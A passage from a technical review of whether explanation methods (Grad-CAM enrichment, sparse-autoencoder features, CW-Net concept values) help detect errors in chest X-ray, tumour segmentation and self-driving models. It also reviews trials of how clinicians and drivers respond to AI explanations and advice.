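The explanation score is anatomical enrichment, introduced earlier, which divides the chest's share of the attribution by its share of the image area. A chest that covers 40% of the image and holds 64% of the attribution scores 64/40, or 1.6. Dividing by area makes scores comparable across hospitals, because some crop their films more tightly than others. A map spread evenly over the image would put 40% of its attribution on the chest at one hospital and perhaps 60% at another, but its enrichment would be 1 at both. A separate network outlines the lungs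 and heart to define the chest region. On average, this region contained at least 96% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal, so it rarely left out the disease.

The table gives the AUROC for telling correct reported findings from false ones. The last two columns combine the margin with a second baseline score, which measures how much the model's outputs on the X-ray and on its mirror image disagree.

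| Model and site | Margin | Enrichment | Both baseline scores | Both, plus enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

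The margin detected errors only modestly well, but it beat enrichment in every row. Enrichment was clearly informative only for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Adding enrichment to the two baseline scores never helped much. No 95% confidence interval for the gain extended above 0.0104, so the data are hard to reconcile with a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

A hospital that could act on only half of the reported findings would also do better to select them by margin. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reported findings were false, compared with 42.1% of the half with the largest margins and 50.3% of the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, 64.8% of the findings selected by enrichment were false, slightly more than the 63.6% of all findings.

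These figures use Grad-CAM, but LIME and SHAP gave similar results on smaller samples. For the transformer, their AUROCs stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site. This comparison matters because Grad-CAM seems to explain the transformer poorly. Grad-CAM's enrichment scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.22 with those from LIME and SHAP. For the convolutional network at Stanford, LIME's AUROC was 0.411, so false findings tended to have more concentrated maps than correct ones.

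The Grad-CAM maps depended on the trained weights, so insensitivity to the model does not explain the poor results. When the researchers randomised the last layer, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer.

### Pointing at the disease

Enrichment only measures whether attribution falls on the chest. Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether the peak of each Grad-CAM map fell on the abnormality itself. For 520 findings at Stanford, other radiologists had marked the most representative point, providing a human comparison. The radiologists' point fell inside the reference outline for 88.8% of findings, the convolutional network's peak for 57.5% and the transformer's for 38.1%.

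The result depended heavily on the finding. The convolutional network's peak fell on the heart in 96% of the annotated NIH cases of an enlarged heart, but on only 5% of the thickened lung linings in the Hanoi data. The transformer's peak never fell on an annotated pneumothorax in the NIH data. A large organ in a fixed place is easy to locate, so a good average could hide failures on the small findings where a reader most needs help.

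When the convolutional network correctly reported a finding at Stanford, its peak was more often in the right place (68.7%, compared with 54.1% for all annotated findings). A runtime monitor could not check the peak's location this way, because the check requires a radiologist's outline of the disease. Enrichment is a cruder substitute that needs only the outline of the chest.

### Why the map's location could have helped

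As mentioned earlier, the total attribution in many Grad-CAM maps repeats the class score. The proof is short. DenseNet-121 ends by averaging each feature map Fₖ over its HW cells, multiplying the average by a weight wₖ and adding a constant b, the bias:

z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/HW) × Σᵢⱼ Fₖ(i, j)

The gradient of z with respect to any cell of map k is therefore wₖ/HW. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps by these gradients. Leaving out the constant 1/HW, and before it removes negative values, the result is the class activation map:

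M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖFₖ(i, j)

Adding up M over all cells gives the double sum in the first equation, multiplied by HW:

Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) = HW(z − b)

For example, take a network with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, weights of 1 and −0.5, and a bias of −0.5:

| Cell | F₁ | F₂ | M = F₁ − 0.5F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
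| Average | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The class score is −0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 1. The four cells of M add up to 6, which equals 4 × (1 + 0.5).

The sum does not show where the attribution lies. Suppose the top row is chest and the bottom row is background. Grad-CAM sets the −2 to zero, which leaves a total of 8, with 6 of it on the chest. That is 75% of the attribution in 50% of the image, so enrichment is 1.5. Swapping the rows of both feature maps leaves the averages and the class score unchanged, so confidence is the same for both X-rays, but only 25% of the attribution is now on the chest and enrichment falls to 0.5.

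For reported findings, the rank correlation between enrichment and the margin was at most 0.15 in absolute value for both models, so enrichment did not just duplicate the margin's information. Enrichment failed because the evidence for confident false findings usually lay in the chest too.

### A relation that reversed between hospitals

Adding an explanation score can make error detection worse, as it did for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the combined detector on half of the NIH test patients. In the NIH data, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often false, so the fit gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). In Hanoi, such findings were more often correct, so the weight had the wrong sign and adding enrichment lowered the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646.

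Refitting the detector on labelled cases from Hanoi turned the weight positive (+0.348) and removed the harm enrichment had caused. Enrichment was still not useful, as the gain was only 0.009 (95% interval −0.008 to 0.024).

The reversal probably comes more from the mix of findings than from how the network processes each one. Within single findings, the median AUROC of enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to chance. But when findings are pooled, a score can appear informative because some findings have both more concentrated maps and fewer errors.

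Infiltration, a hazy density in the lung, probably contributed to this reversal. The network's maps for it were among the least concentrated at both sites. At the NIH, 18% of the test films were labeled with infiltration, but in Hanoi only 58 of 3,000 were. The network reported it 195 times in Hanoi, so at least 137 of those reports were false. Low enrichment there therefore often accompanied a report of infiltration, which was usually wrong. A hospital could see a similar reversal after opening a new ward, even if the scanner and the model stayed the same.

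Within findings, the margin was more dependable than enrichment. For the convolutional network, 20 combinations of finding and site had enough correct and false reports to test. The margin beat chance in 14 of them, and enrichment beat chance in three. For the transformer, the margin beat chance in 18 of 23 combinations, and enrichment did so in none.

### Missed findings

Enrichment was more informative about findings that the convolutional network missed, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected of a plausible map. In Hanoi, a missed finding had higher enrichment than a correct negative 78% of the time. A missed abnormality often produces strong evidence in the chest that falls just short of the threshold. The margin already captures most of these near misses, so adding enrichment barely improved a detector fitted at the NIH.

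Refitting with local labels raised the AUROC for detecting missed findings. At Stanford, it rose by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. In Hanoi, it rose by 0.024 for the convolutional network. These are the clearest benefits of enrichment in the study, but Chapagai and colleagues added this analysis after completing their planned analyses, so it needs confirmation on new data.

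Outdated thresholds may account for part of the gain. With a threshold tuned on NIH data, the convolutional network detected 42% of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases at the NIH but only one of 121 at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford films with an AUROC of 0.83. If its scores were simply lower at Stanford, many missed cases would fall far below the threshold and look like confident negatives. A concentrated map could then reveal evidence that was not apparent from the margin, but a lower threshold would catch many of those cases directly. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using local labels to adjust thresholds and confidence scores before trying to improve an explanation-based check. They did not test whether enrichment would still help after this adjustment.

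### How far the negative result extends

The study tests only one summary of an attribution map, enrichment, which cannot detect attribution that falls on the wrong part of the chest, such as a map for an enlarged heart that highlights the top of a lung. The researchers did not train a classifier on whole maps, as Mohseni and colleagues did for steering errors, or test whether disagreement between explainers could flag errors. This disagreement was large for the convolutional network, where the rank correlation between LIME's enrichment scores and those of the other two methods ranged from 0.06 to 0.45.

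Label errors may also have weakened the NIH results. A program extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, so some findings counted as false were probably real. Their maps would look like those of correct findings, which would push the AUROC of enrichment towards 0.5. The external sites had labels from panels of radiologists, and enrichment was still at chance at Stanford. But Stanford supplied only 480 reported findings for the convolutional network, and only 16 of its films showed a pneumothorax.

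The study had no radiologists read films with the heatmaps, so it does not measure whether people can spot errors that enrichment misses.

### Detecting failed cancer outlines from internal features

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, looked for signs of failure in a segmentation model's internal activity instead of in an attribution map. They adapted MedSAM, a vision transformer that outlines structures in medical images, to outline tumours of the prostate, pancreas and brain. An outline counts as a failure if its Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline, is at or below a chosen threshold. The detector works in five steps:

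1. Run the scan through the segmentation model and record the activity h of each image patch at six layers, from early to late.
2. At each layer, use a sparse autoencoder to convert h into 1,536 features.
3. Join the features from the six layers into a list of 9,216 numbers.
4. Label outlines from the segmentation model's own training and validation scans as successes or failures.
5. Train a classifier on these lists to predict failure.

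The autoencoder in the second step computes

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

and a second set of weights reconstructs h from z. Training keeps the reconstruction close to the original while allowing only about eight active features per patch. The classifier is XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

On the prostate scans, successful outlines had more active features, with higher values, than failed ones. The averages differed by more than 1.8 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues named a feature if its active area overlapped enough with a structure experts had annotated, and two radiologists agreed with all the names in a sample. One feature corresponds to tumour tissue. In a published pair of examples, it is strongly active in the successful case and almost inactive in the failed one. Other features that help predict failure match nothing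 that people can name, so an alarm may come with only a partial explanation.

The researchers amplified the tumour feature to test whether it affects the outline. The average Dice score fell by 0.173, mostly because the model outlined tumours where there were none. Amplifying a random feature raised the score by 0.035. The tumour feature therefore influences the output, but the test does not establish that a weak tumour feature causes the failures the detector catches.

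The researchers also used the detector to correct outlines by deleting patches it rated as likely errors. This can remove a false tumour but cannot restore a missed one. On the prostate scans, the average Dice score fell from 0.513 to 0.501, although some examples improved.

### The transfer test

Ma and colleagues trained the detector on prostate scans from three Dutch centres and tested it without changes on Prostate158, a separate collection of 158 scans. It reached an AUROC of 73.6%. Four scores based on the model's output had AUROCs between 48.0% and 53.1%: highest probability, mean probability, entropy, and energy, which combines the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities.

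An AUROC of 73.6% is useful for ranking cases but modest for a safety alarm. FPR95 was 64.4%, so if failures are the positive class, a threshold that caught 95% of them would also flag 64% of the acceptable outlines. The paper reports no confidence interval. If each scan is one case, the interval would extend roughly eight points either side of 73.6%, which still excludes the 50% expected by chance.

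The output scores gave near-random results. The highest probability had an AUROC of 50.0% and an FPR95 of 100%, as would happen if nearly every scan received the same score. Tumours are small, and a segmentation model classifies most of the background with near certainty. If the score is the highest probability anywhere in the image, it will be close to 1 whether the tumour outline is good or bad. A score restricted to the outline's edge might have done better.

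A separate experiment on the Dutch scans includes a stronger comparison method, which makes six flipped or brightened versions of each image and measures how much the resulting outlines disagree. The table gives F1, which is like the F3 score described earlier but weights missed failures and false alarms equally.

| Detector | F1 | Average Dice after correction | Runs of the segmentation model |
|---|---|---|---|
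| Segmentation model alone | 0.359 | 0.513 | 1 |
| Disagreement between altered images | 0.592 | 0.434 | 6 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.635 | 0.501 | 1 |

Disagreement gave most of the improvement in F1 without any training on failures. The autoencoder features were still better at detecting failures and did much less damage when used for correction. The transfer test does not include disagreement, so it is unknown which would detect more failures on unfamiliar scans.

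The added computing time is acceptable for most hospital uses. The segmentation model takes 126 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor. The six autoencoders add 3.7%, the figure Ma and colleagues emphasise for routine use. Raising an alarm also requires the classifier, and the full pipeline takes 176 milliseconds, 40% longer than the model alone.

The method needs a new set of autoencoders for each type of cancer. It labels failure only as present or absent, so it does not distinguish a false tumour from a badly drawn edge. The analysis of single features compares true tumours with false ones, so it does not show how well those features reveal a tumour that the model missed entirely.

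### Concepts or training on failures

Unlike the output scores, the autoencoder detector uses internal features and learned from labelled failures. A fair test would use the same labels to train a classifier on output measurements, such as the size of the outline, the probabilities along its edge and the disagreement between outputs for altered images. In Advani's driving experiments, trained monitors that used only inputs and outputs did better than those that used internal activity.

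Ma and colleagues exclude methods that change how the segmentation model is trained, because hospitals usually receive a finished model from a supplier. That reason does not apply to methods that train a separate network and leave the segmentation model unchanged. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* describes several research groups that have trained such networks to estimate an outline's Dice score from the image and the outline.

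The study also does not report a classifier trained on the raw activity h, which would show whether the autoencoder helps with detection. The autoencoder computes its features from h, so they cannot contain information that h lacks, but they might make the information in h easier to learn from a small number of failures. If a classifier on h performed equally well, the autoencoder's only benefit would be to explain the alarms.

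*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) trains sets of decision trees on a lung tumour model's raw internal features, without a sparse autoencoder. The method is designed to detect unfamiliar scans, so it does not show whether these features can flag individual failures.

Tumour size could also explain part of the result. Large tumours tend to have higher Dice scores, because a one-pixel error along the edge affects the score less, and they cover more patches in which tumour features can be active. A detector could therefore predict failure largely by estimating size. Comparing successes and failures among tumours of similar size would test this.

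### What the medical benchmarks add

The chest X-ray result fits earlier comparisons. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine confidence scores on six datasets, and none consistently beat the confidence baseline. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate, but they were not consistently better at detecting errors once the metrics controlled for accuracy. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jäger, 2023) extended the comparison to many kinds of image changes across four biomedical datasets. Again, no method tested beat the baseline overall.

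The newest benchmark, by Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues (2026), includes a nearest-neighbour score that uses SHAP values to weight the classifier's internal features. They released their methods as a software library called *FailCatcher*. The benchmark compares this score with an unweighted version, an ensemble, disagreement between predictions on altered images, and several other scores. It covers eight internal test sets, including breast, skin and blood-cell images, as well as external data. Its main finding, as Chapagai and colleagues summarise it, is again that no score consistently outperforms simple baselines across tasks and changes in the data.

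Segmentation has a stronger simple method, which is to average the pairwise Dice scores between the outlines drawn by the members of an ensemble. A low average suggests a failure. If three networks produce outlines with pairwise scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, the average is 0.8. *Comparative Benchmarking* tested detectors on five collections of three-dimensional scans, with realistic differences between the training and test data, and this method performed best. The benchmark also found that a detector's performance depends heavily on how it combines pixel scores. An average of pixel uncertainty, for instance, varies with the size of the object. Ma and colleagues did not compare their method with an ensemble. They compared it with simple pixel scores and, on the Dutch scans, with a method that applies the same pairwise Dice calculation to one network's outlines of altered versions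 of an image.

Confidence can also fail when a model moves to a new population. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) examines the confidence that eight models state in words when they answer questions about brain MRI scans. It reports that, for all eight models, the correlation between this confidence and correctness had opposite signs in glioma patients and healthy volunteers. Confidence depended more on which answer a model gave than on whether the answer was right. For example, if a model is more confident when it answers "tumour", its confident answers will mostly be right in patients with tumours and all be wrong in healthy volunteers. This resembles the reversal of enrichment between the NIH and Hanoi.

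Fazla and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in 12 models that answer clinical questions about images. Eight methods of estimating uncertainty worked worst where the models were least accurate. When the researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell sharply but uncertainty barely changed. The margin's steadier performance on chest X-rays may therefore not carry over to other kinds of model, and a hospital needs to validate a confidence baseline on its own patients too.

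### What would reconcile the two results

The two studies could both be right, because a model's internal activity may contain signs of error that do not affect where its attribution falls. For example, a skin fold and the edge of a collapsed lung can lie in the same place, so their enrichment would be the same. If the network has separate features for the two, a classifier trained on those features could learn that one of them often accompanies false reports. If the network represents both as the same thin line, its internal features would not distinguish them any better than the attribution map does.

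It is also possible that the advantage of internal features would shrink against stronger comparators. To find out, researchers could train several failure detectors on the same labelled cases from one model. One would use only output measurements, including disagreement between altered images. The others would add raw activity, autoencoder features or enrichment to those measurements. Each possible result on new cases would have a different meaning:

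| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Output measurements alone do as well as the rest | The advantage in the cancer study came from training on failures or from weak comparators |
| Raw activity and autoencoder features help equally | Internal activity adds information, and the autoencoder mainly helps to explain alarms |
| Autoencoder features help more than raw activity | Breaking the activity into features improves detection |

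The chest X-ray models would be a good place to start testing a failure classifier. DenseNet-121 already reduces each film to 1,024 averaged features before it computes the class scores, so the classifier would need little extra computation. Chapagai and colleagues have used these features to train other diagnostic models. The researchers would have to fit the classifier on NIH data, freeze it, and test it on data from Stanford and Hanoi. They would need to report results separately for each finding so that a change in the mix of findings is not mistaken for better detection. The cancer detector needs the same test at more than one new hospital, because the detector's relation to failure could hold in one external dataset and reverse in the next.

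## Showing explanations to clinicians, drivers and operators

Some products don't turn the explanation into an alarm. They show it to a radiologist, a driver or a plant operator and rely on that person to notice an error. This works only if the explanation differs when the model is wrong, the person sees the difference in the time available, and the person then acts on it:

P(caught) = P(explanation differs) × P(person notices it) × P(person acts on it)

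Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. If the three probabilities are 80%, 60% and 80%, the explanation leads the person to catch about 38% of errors. Automatic scores from attribution maps measure only the first step, while trials with people measure all three together.

### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial of image-based explanations in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 clinicians in the United States to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure. Every case included symptoms, examination findings and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged two cases without a model, three with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw the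 explanations. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound predictions | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Sound predictions with explanations | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could be chance. Given that interval, explanations might undo more than half of the harm or make it slightly worse. Explanations also added about 1.5 points with the sound model, so there is no clear sign that they helped more when the model was wrong.

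According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians either missed this warning or did not let it change their diagnosis.

### What people look at instead

The debugging study by Adebayo and colleagues in 2020 included a test with 54 people, who played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and the attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings:

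| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who rated the background model said that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. They more firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, a model with reset weights and one applied to unfamiliar breeds, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about. Still, an explanation is of little use to a radiologist who can already see that a prediction is wrong.

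Eye-tracking measures this behaviour more directly. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a researcher playing the nurse and a screen of treatment advice. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They looked at unsafe advice 37% more often than at safe advice, but they gave no more attention to the explanations beside it and did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often. Only 19 of the doctors provided usable eye-tracking data.

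The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion count as stops. This recall is good, but the unsafe doses were extreme, so they were easy to recognise. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. At these rates, if one recommendation in 20 were unsafe, only about 13% of those they stopped would be unsafe.

### Over-reliance on persuasive evidence

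Wrong AI advice can mislead even experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An explanation would have to counter this tendency to follow wrong advice in order to help radiologists detect errors.

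Sometimes the explanation strengthens the tendency instead. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a language-model assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. 46 physicians answered questions alone, read CORA's answers and sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

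CORA's answers were wrong more often when none of the cited sources supported them. Three physicians judged whether any source supported each of its answers to 192 questions. By majority vote, 154 answers were supported, of which 11 were wrong, and 38 were unsupported, of which 13 were wrong. Flagging every unsupported answer would therefore have caught 13 of the 24 errors, and about a third of the flagged answers would have been wrong.

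Physicians found CORA's errors harder to resist when a source seemed to support them. When a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases with it. These groups are small, and the cases were not randomly assigned to them. Physicians may have judged a source supportive because they already found the answer convincing.

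Attribution maps have had less effect in some trials. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with the model's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger improvement with Grad-CAM, from 96.7% to 99.9% for three radiologists. But they read the same scans twice, always without the maps first, so the second look may explain part of the improvement.

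Reviews find that explanations have both benefits and harms. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, though individual clinicians often could not tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

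Training may not stop clinicians from relying too much on AI advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which lessons in AI literacy did not eliminate overreliance on a language model's diagnostic advice. It also cites controlled studies by Cabitza and colleagues in which the more common failure was ignoring good advice. Making clinicians more suspicious could therefore reduce overreliance but lead them to ignore good advice more often.

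### CW-Net and the cyclist

Explanations have done better in driving, where researchers at MIT and the company Motional built them into the decision itself. Their system, the concept-wrapper network or CW-Net, appeared in Nature in September 2026. Motional's planner proposes several paths for the car, encodes each path and the surrounding scene as a list of numbers zᵢ, and computes a score R(zᵢ) for how closely the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, an earlier version of the Nature paper, replace R with two steps:

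cᵢ = C(zᵢ)

score = R′(cᵢ)

The classifier C assigns values to concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". R′ computes the score from those values alone. During training, C learns from scenes with labelled concepts and R′ learns to choose the same paths as the original planner, while the rest of the network stays fixed. In simulation, the driving results differed by less than 1%. The published version learned from 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

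The researchers then tested the system in a real car on a private track, where a safety driver could see the concept probabilities on a screen. The car stopped for a cyclist every time, which suggested that the planner had taken the cyclist into account, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this over repeated tests and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

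Later analysis supported the driver's caution. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and produced paths that would have led to a collision. A separate rule-based backup system had stopped the car. A simpler check might also have found the fault, for example by comparing the planned path with the cyclist's position or counting how often the backup system intervened. The track test did not compare CW-Net with such checks.

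In another test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed a high probability of "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. This suggested a different cause, as a suspicious heatmap might. When the researchers tested this hypothesis by removing the cone, the car still stopped.

Kenny and colleagues also re-created three events from the track for 120 people online. Participants who saw CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver's initial, mistaken belief than those who saw generic explanations, with average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46. The difference is very large, at 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d). But the researchers had chosen events in which the explanation corrected the driver, so the effect in ordinary driving could be much smaller.

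The Nature paper also includes studies of how well people predict the car's behaviour. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes one with nine experts from Motional and 30 other people, and another that analysed data from 99 participants. The second compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and the concepts helped people predict what the car would do, including during surprising events. Neither study shows that the display prevents crashes. Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities, and they may not have that time when the car is about to fail.

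### Concepts inside the decision path

A heatmap is calculated separately from the decision it describes, so replacing the heatmap method doesn't change how the car drives. In CW-Net, however, the concept values are the only input to the final score, so two paths with the same values must receive the same score.

An engineer can therefore change a concept value and calculate the effect on the decision. In an invented example, each path's score is 1 − 2a, where a is the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle". If a is 0.7 for the path that continues and 0.3 for the path that stops, the scores are −0.4 and 0.4, so the car stops. If the engineer lowers a to 0.2 for the path that continues, its score rises to 0.6 and the car continues.

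Even with this link, the concepts can be wrong. At the traffic cone, the explanation was faithful because the planner acted as if a stopped vehicle were there, but there was none. CW-Net explains only the planner, so it could not show that the backup system had stopped the car for the cyclist. It also cannot explain why the planner gave a concept a high value.

The concept names can also mislead. In the 2024 version, average precision was 23% and recall was 77%, so the classifier often reported concepts that were absent. The Rundown notes that the published version still makes classification errors. A low probability of "close to cyclist" could therefore mean that the planner ignores the cyclist, or that the planner takes the cyclist into account but the classifier missed it.

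Concept values can also carry information that their names do not describe. MIT News calls this information leakage in an article about a related method. For example, the difference between 0.71 and 0.72 for "close to another vehicle" might encode the curve of the road. Leakage is one possible reason CW-Net could imitate the planner so closely in 2024 despite its many concept errors. A developer could check for leakage by rounding the concept values, or replacing them with the correct labels, and seeing how much the driving changes.

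### False reassurance about individual patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorously validating a model both inside and outside the hospital where it was developed, and warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

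A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is, so a doctor may assume that the model used the same sign a doctor would. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said the heatmap boosts confidence "because I can see what it saw". Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Babic and colleagues call this kind of false impression "ersatz understanding".

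Defenders of explanations say they can help audit a model across many patients. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and used a priest's visit as a strong predictor. Its predictions could become wrong if visiting patterns changed, and clinicians are well placed to recognise such a cue. This use is compatible with Ghassemi and colleagues' argument, because auditing a model does not require each explanation to be reliable for the individual patient.

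Another response is to use models that are interpretable by design. Grote, a philosopher, compares this approach with adding explanations afterwards and with relying on a model's proven accuracy, and considers it the most promising of the three. CW-Net takes this approach in driving, although leakage means that models interpretable by design need testing too.

Even after validation, a hospital may know that a model is right for 95% of patients without knowing which patients are in the other 5%. Ghassemi and colleagues argue persuasively that a heatmap should not be used to identify them unless it can be shown to separate right from wrong outputs. Without that evidence, the hospital needs a validated confidence score or another runtime monitor.

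The evidence that explanations cause harm is weaker than the evidence that they fail to help. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss in the JAMA trial as part of its case against explanations, but clinicians who saw the same biased predictions without explanations lost 11.3 points. The trial shows that explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from biased predictions, but it does not show that they made the errors worse.

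### Withholding poor explanations

If poor explanations mislead people, a system could decline to show them. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector called REX that estimates the quality of each explanation. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the decision to a person. REX learns from the attributions, measures of their faithfulness and stability, and labels that mark each explanation as good or poor.

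The table gives the AUROC for separating good explanations from poor ones on three of their datasets:

| Score | Breast cancer surgery | Sleep or wakefulness | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| REX | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Model's confidence | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Unfamiliarity of the input | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Unfamiliarity of the explanation | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

On the sleep data, the model's more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. A confidence threshold would therefore have kept many of the explanations that REX is meant to remove.

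The comparison gives REX an advantage, however, because REX received the faithfulness and stability measurements as inputs, and these partly determined which explanations counted as good. An explanation counted as good only if it was not among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable and also passed a simulated test of plausibility. Stradiotti and colleagues also collected 1,050 explanations with five human annotations each, which provide a more realistic test.

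None of these AUROCs measures how well wrong predictions are detected. A correct prediction can have a poor explanation, and a model that mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax can produce a faithful, stable and plausible map. Filtering out implausible maps might make the remaining errors more convincing, because readers would see only plausible maps. Developers should therefore measure how many wrong and correct outputs the filter withholds, and compare the filter with a confidence threshold that withholds the same number of outputs.

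### Testing the person and the model together

A team test should record the person's initial decision, the model's output and the person's final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the developer can assign people at random to different displays:

| Display | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No second opinion | The effect of simply reconsidering the case |
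| Prediction alone | The effect of the model |
| Prediction and confidence score | Whether a simpler signal is enough |
| Prediction and explanation | The proposed product |
| Prediction and shuffled explanation | Whether the explanation's content matters |

The last display acts as a placebo. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the feature contributions in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If shuffled explanations raise confidence as much as real ones, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

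Average accuracy can hide harmful changes of mind, so Chanda and colleagues use two further measures:

reliance on correct advice = wrong answers corrected / cases where the person was wrong and the model right

resistance to wrong advice = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the model wrong

For CORA, the two rates were 64% (110/171) and 65% (31/48). Ideally both would be 100%. A person who always follows the model scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a person who always ignores it scores the reverse.

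The test has to include enough cases in which the model is wrong. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in the CORA study tested whether people resisted wrong advice, and the 95% interval for the resistance rate ran from 51% to 78%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take about 350 such decisions, or more than 5,000 decisions in total at the same error rate. Adding extra errors reduces the total needed, but people may become more suspicious if the model fails often. The errors should also include silent failures from real use, because people can reject absurd outputs without help.

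The results then need adjusting to the error rate expected in practice. In the JAMA trial, showing predictions without explanations would leave average accuracy unchanged if about 20% of them came from the biased model, because the 2.9-point gain on the rest would offset the 11.3-point loss on those. With explanations, the break-even share would be about 33%. Both figures are rough because the intervals are wide, but they show why a trial with only sound predictions cannot establish that a display is safe.

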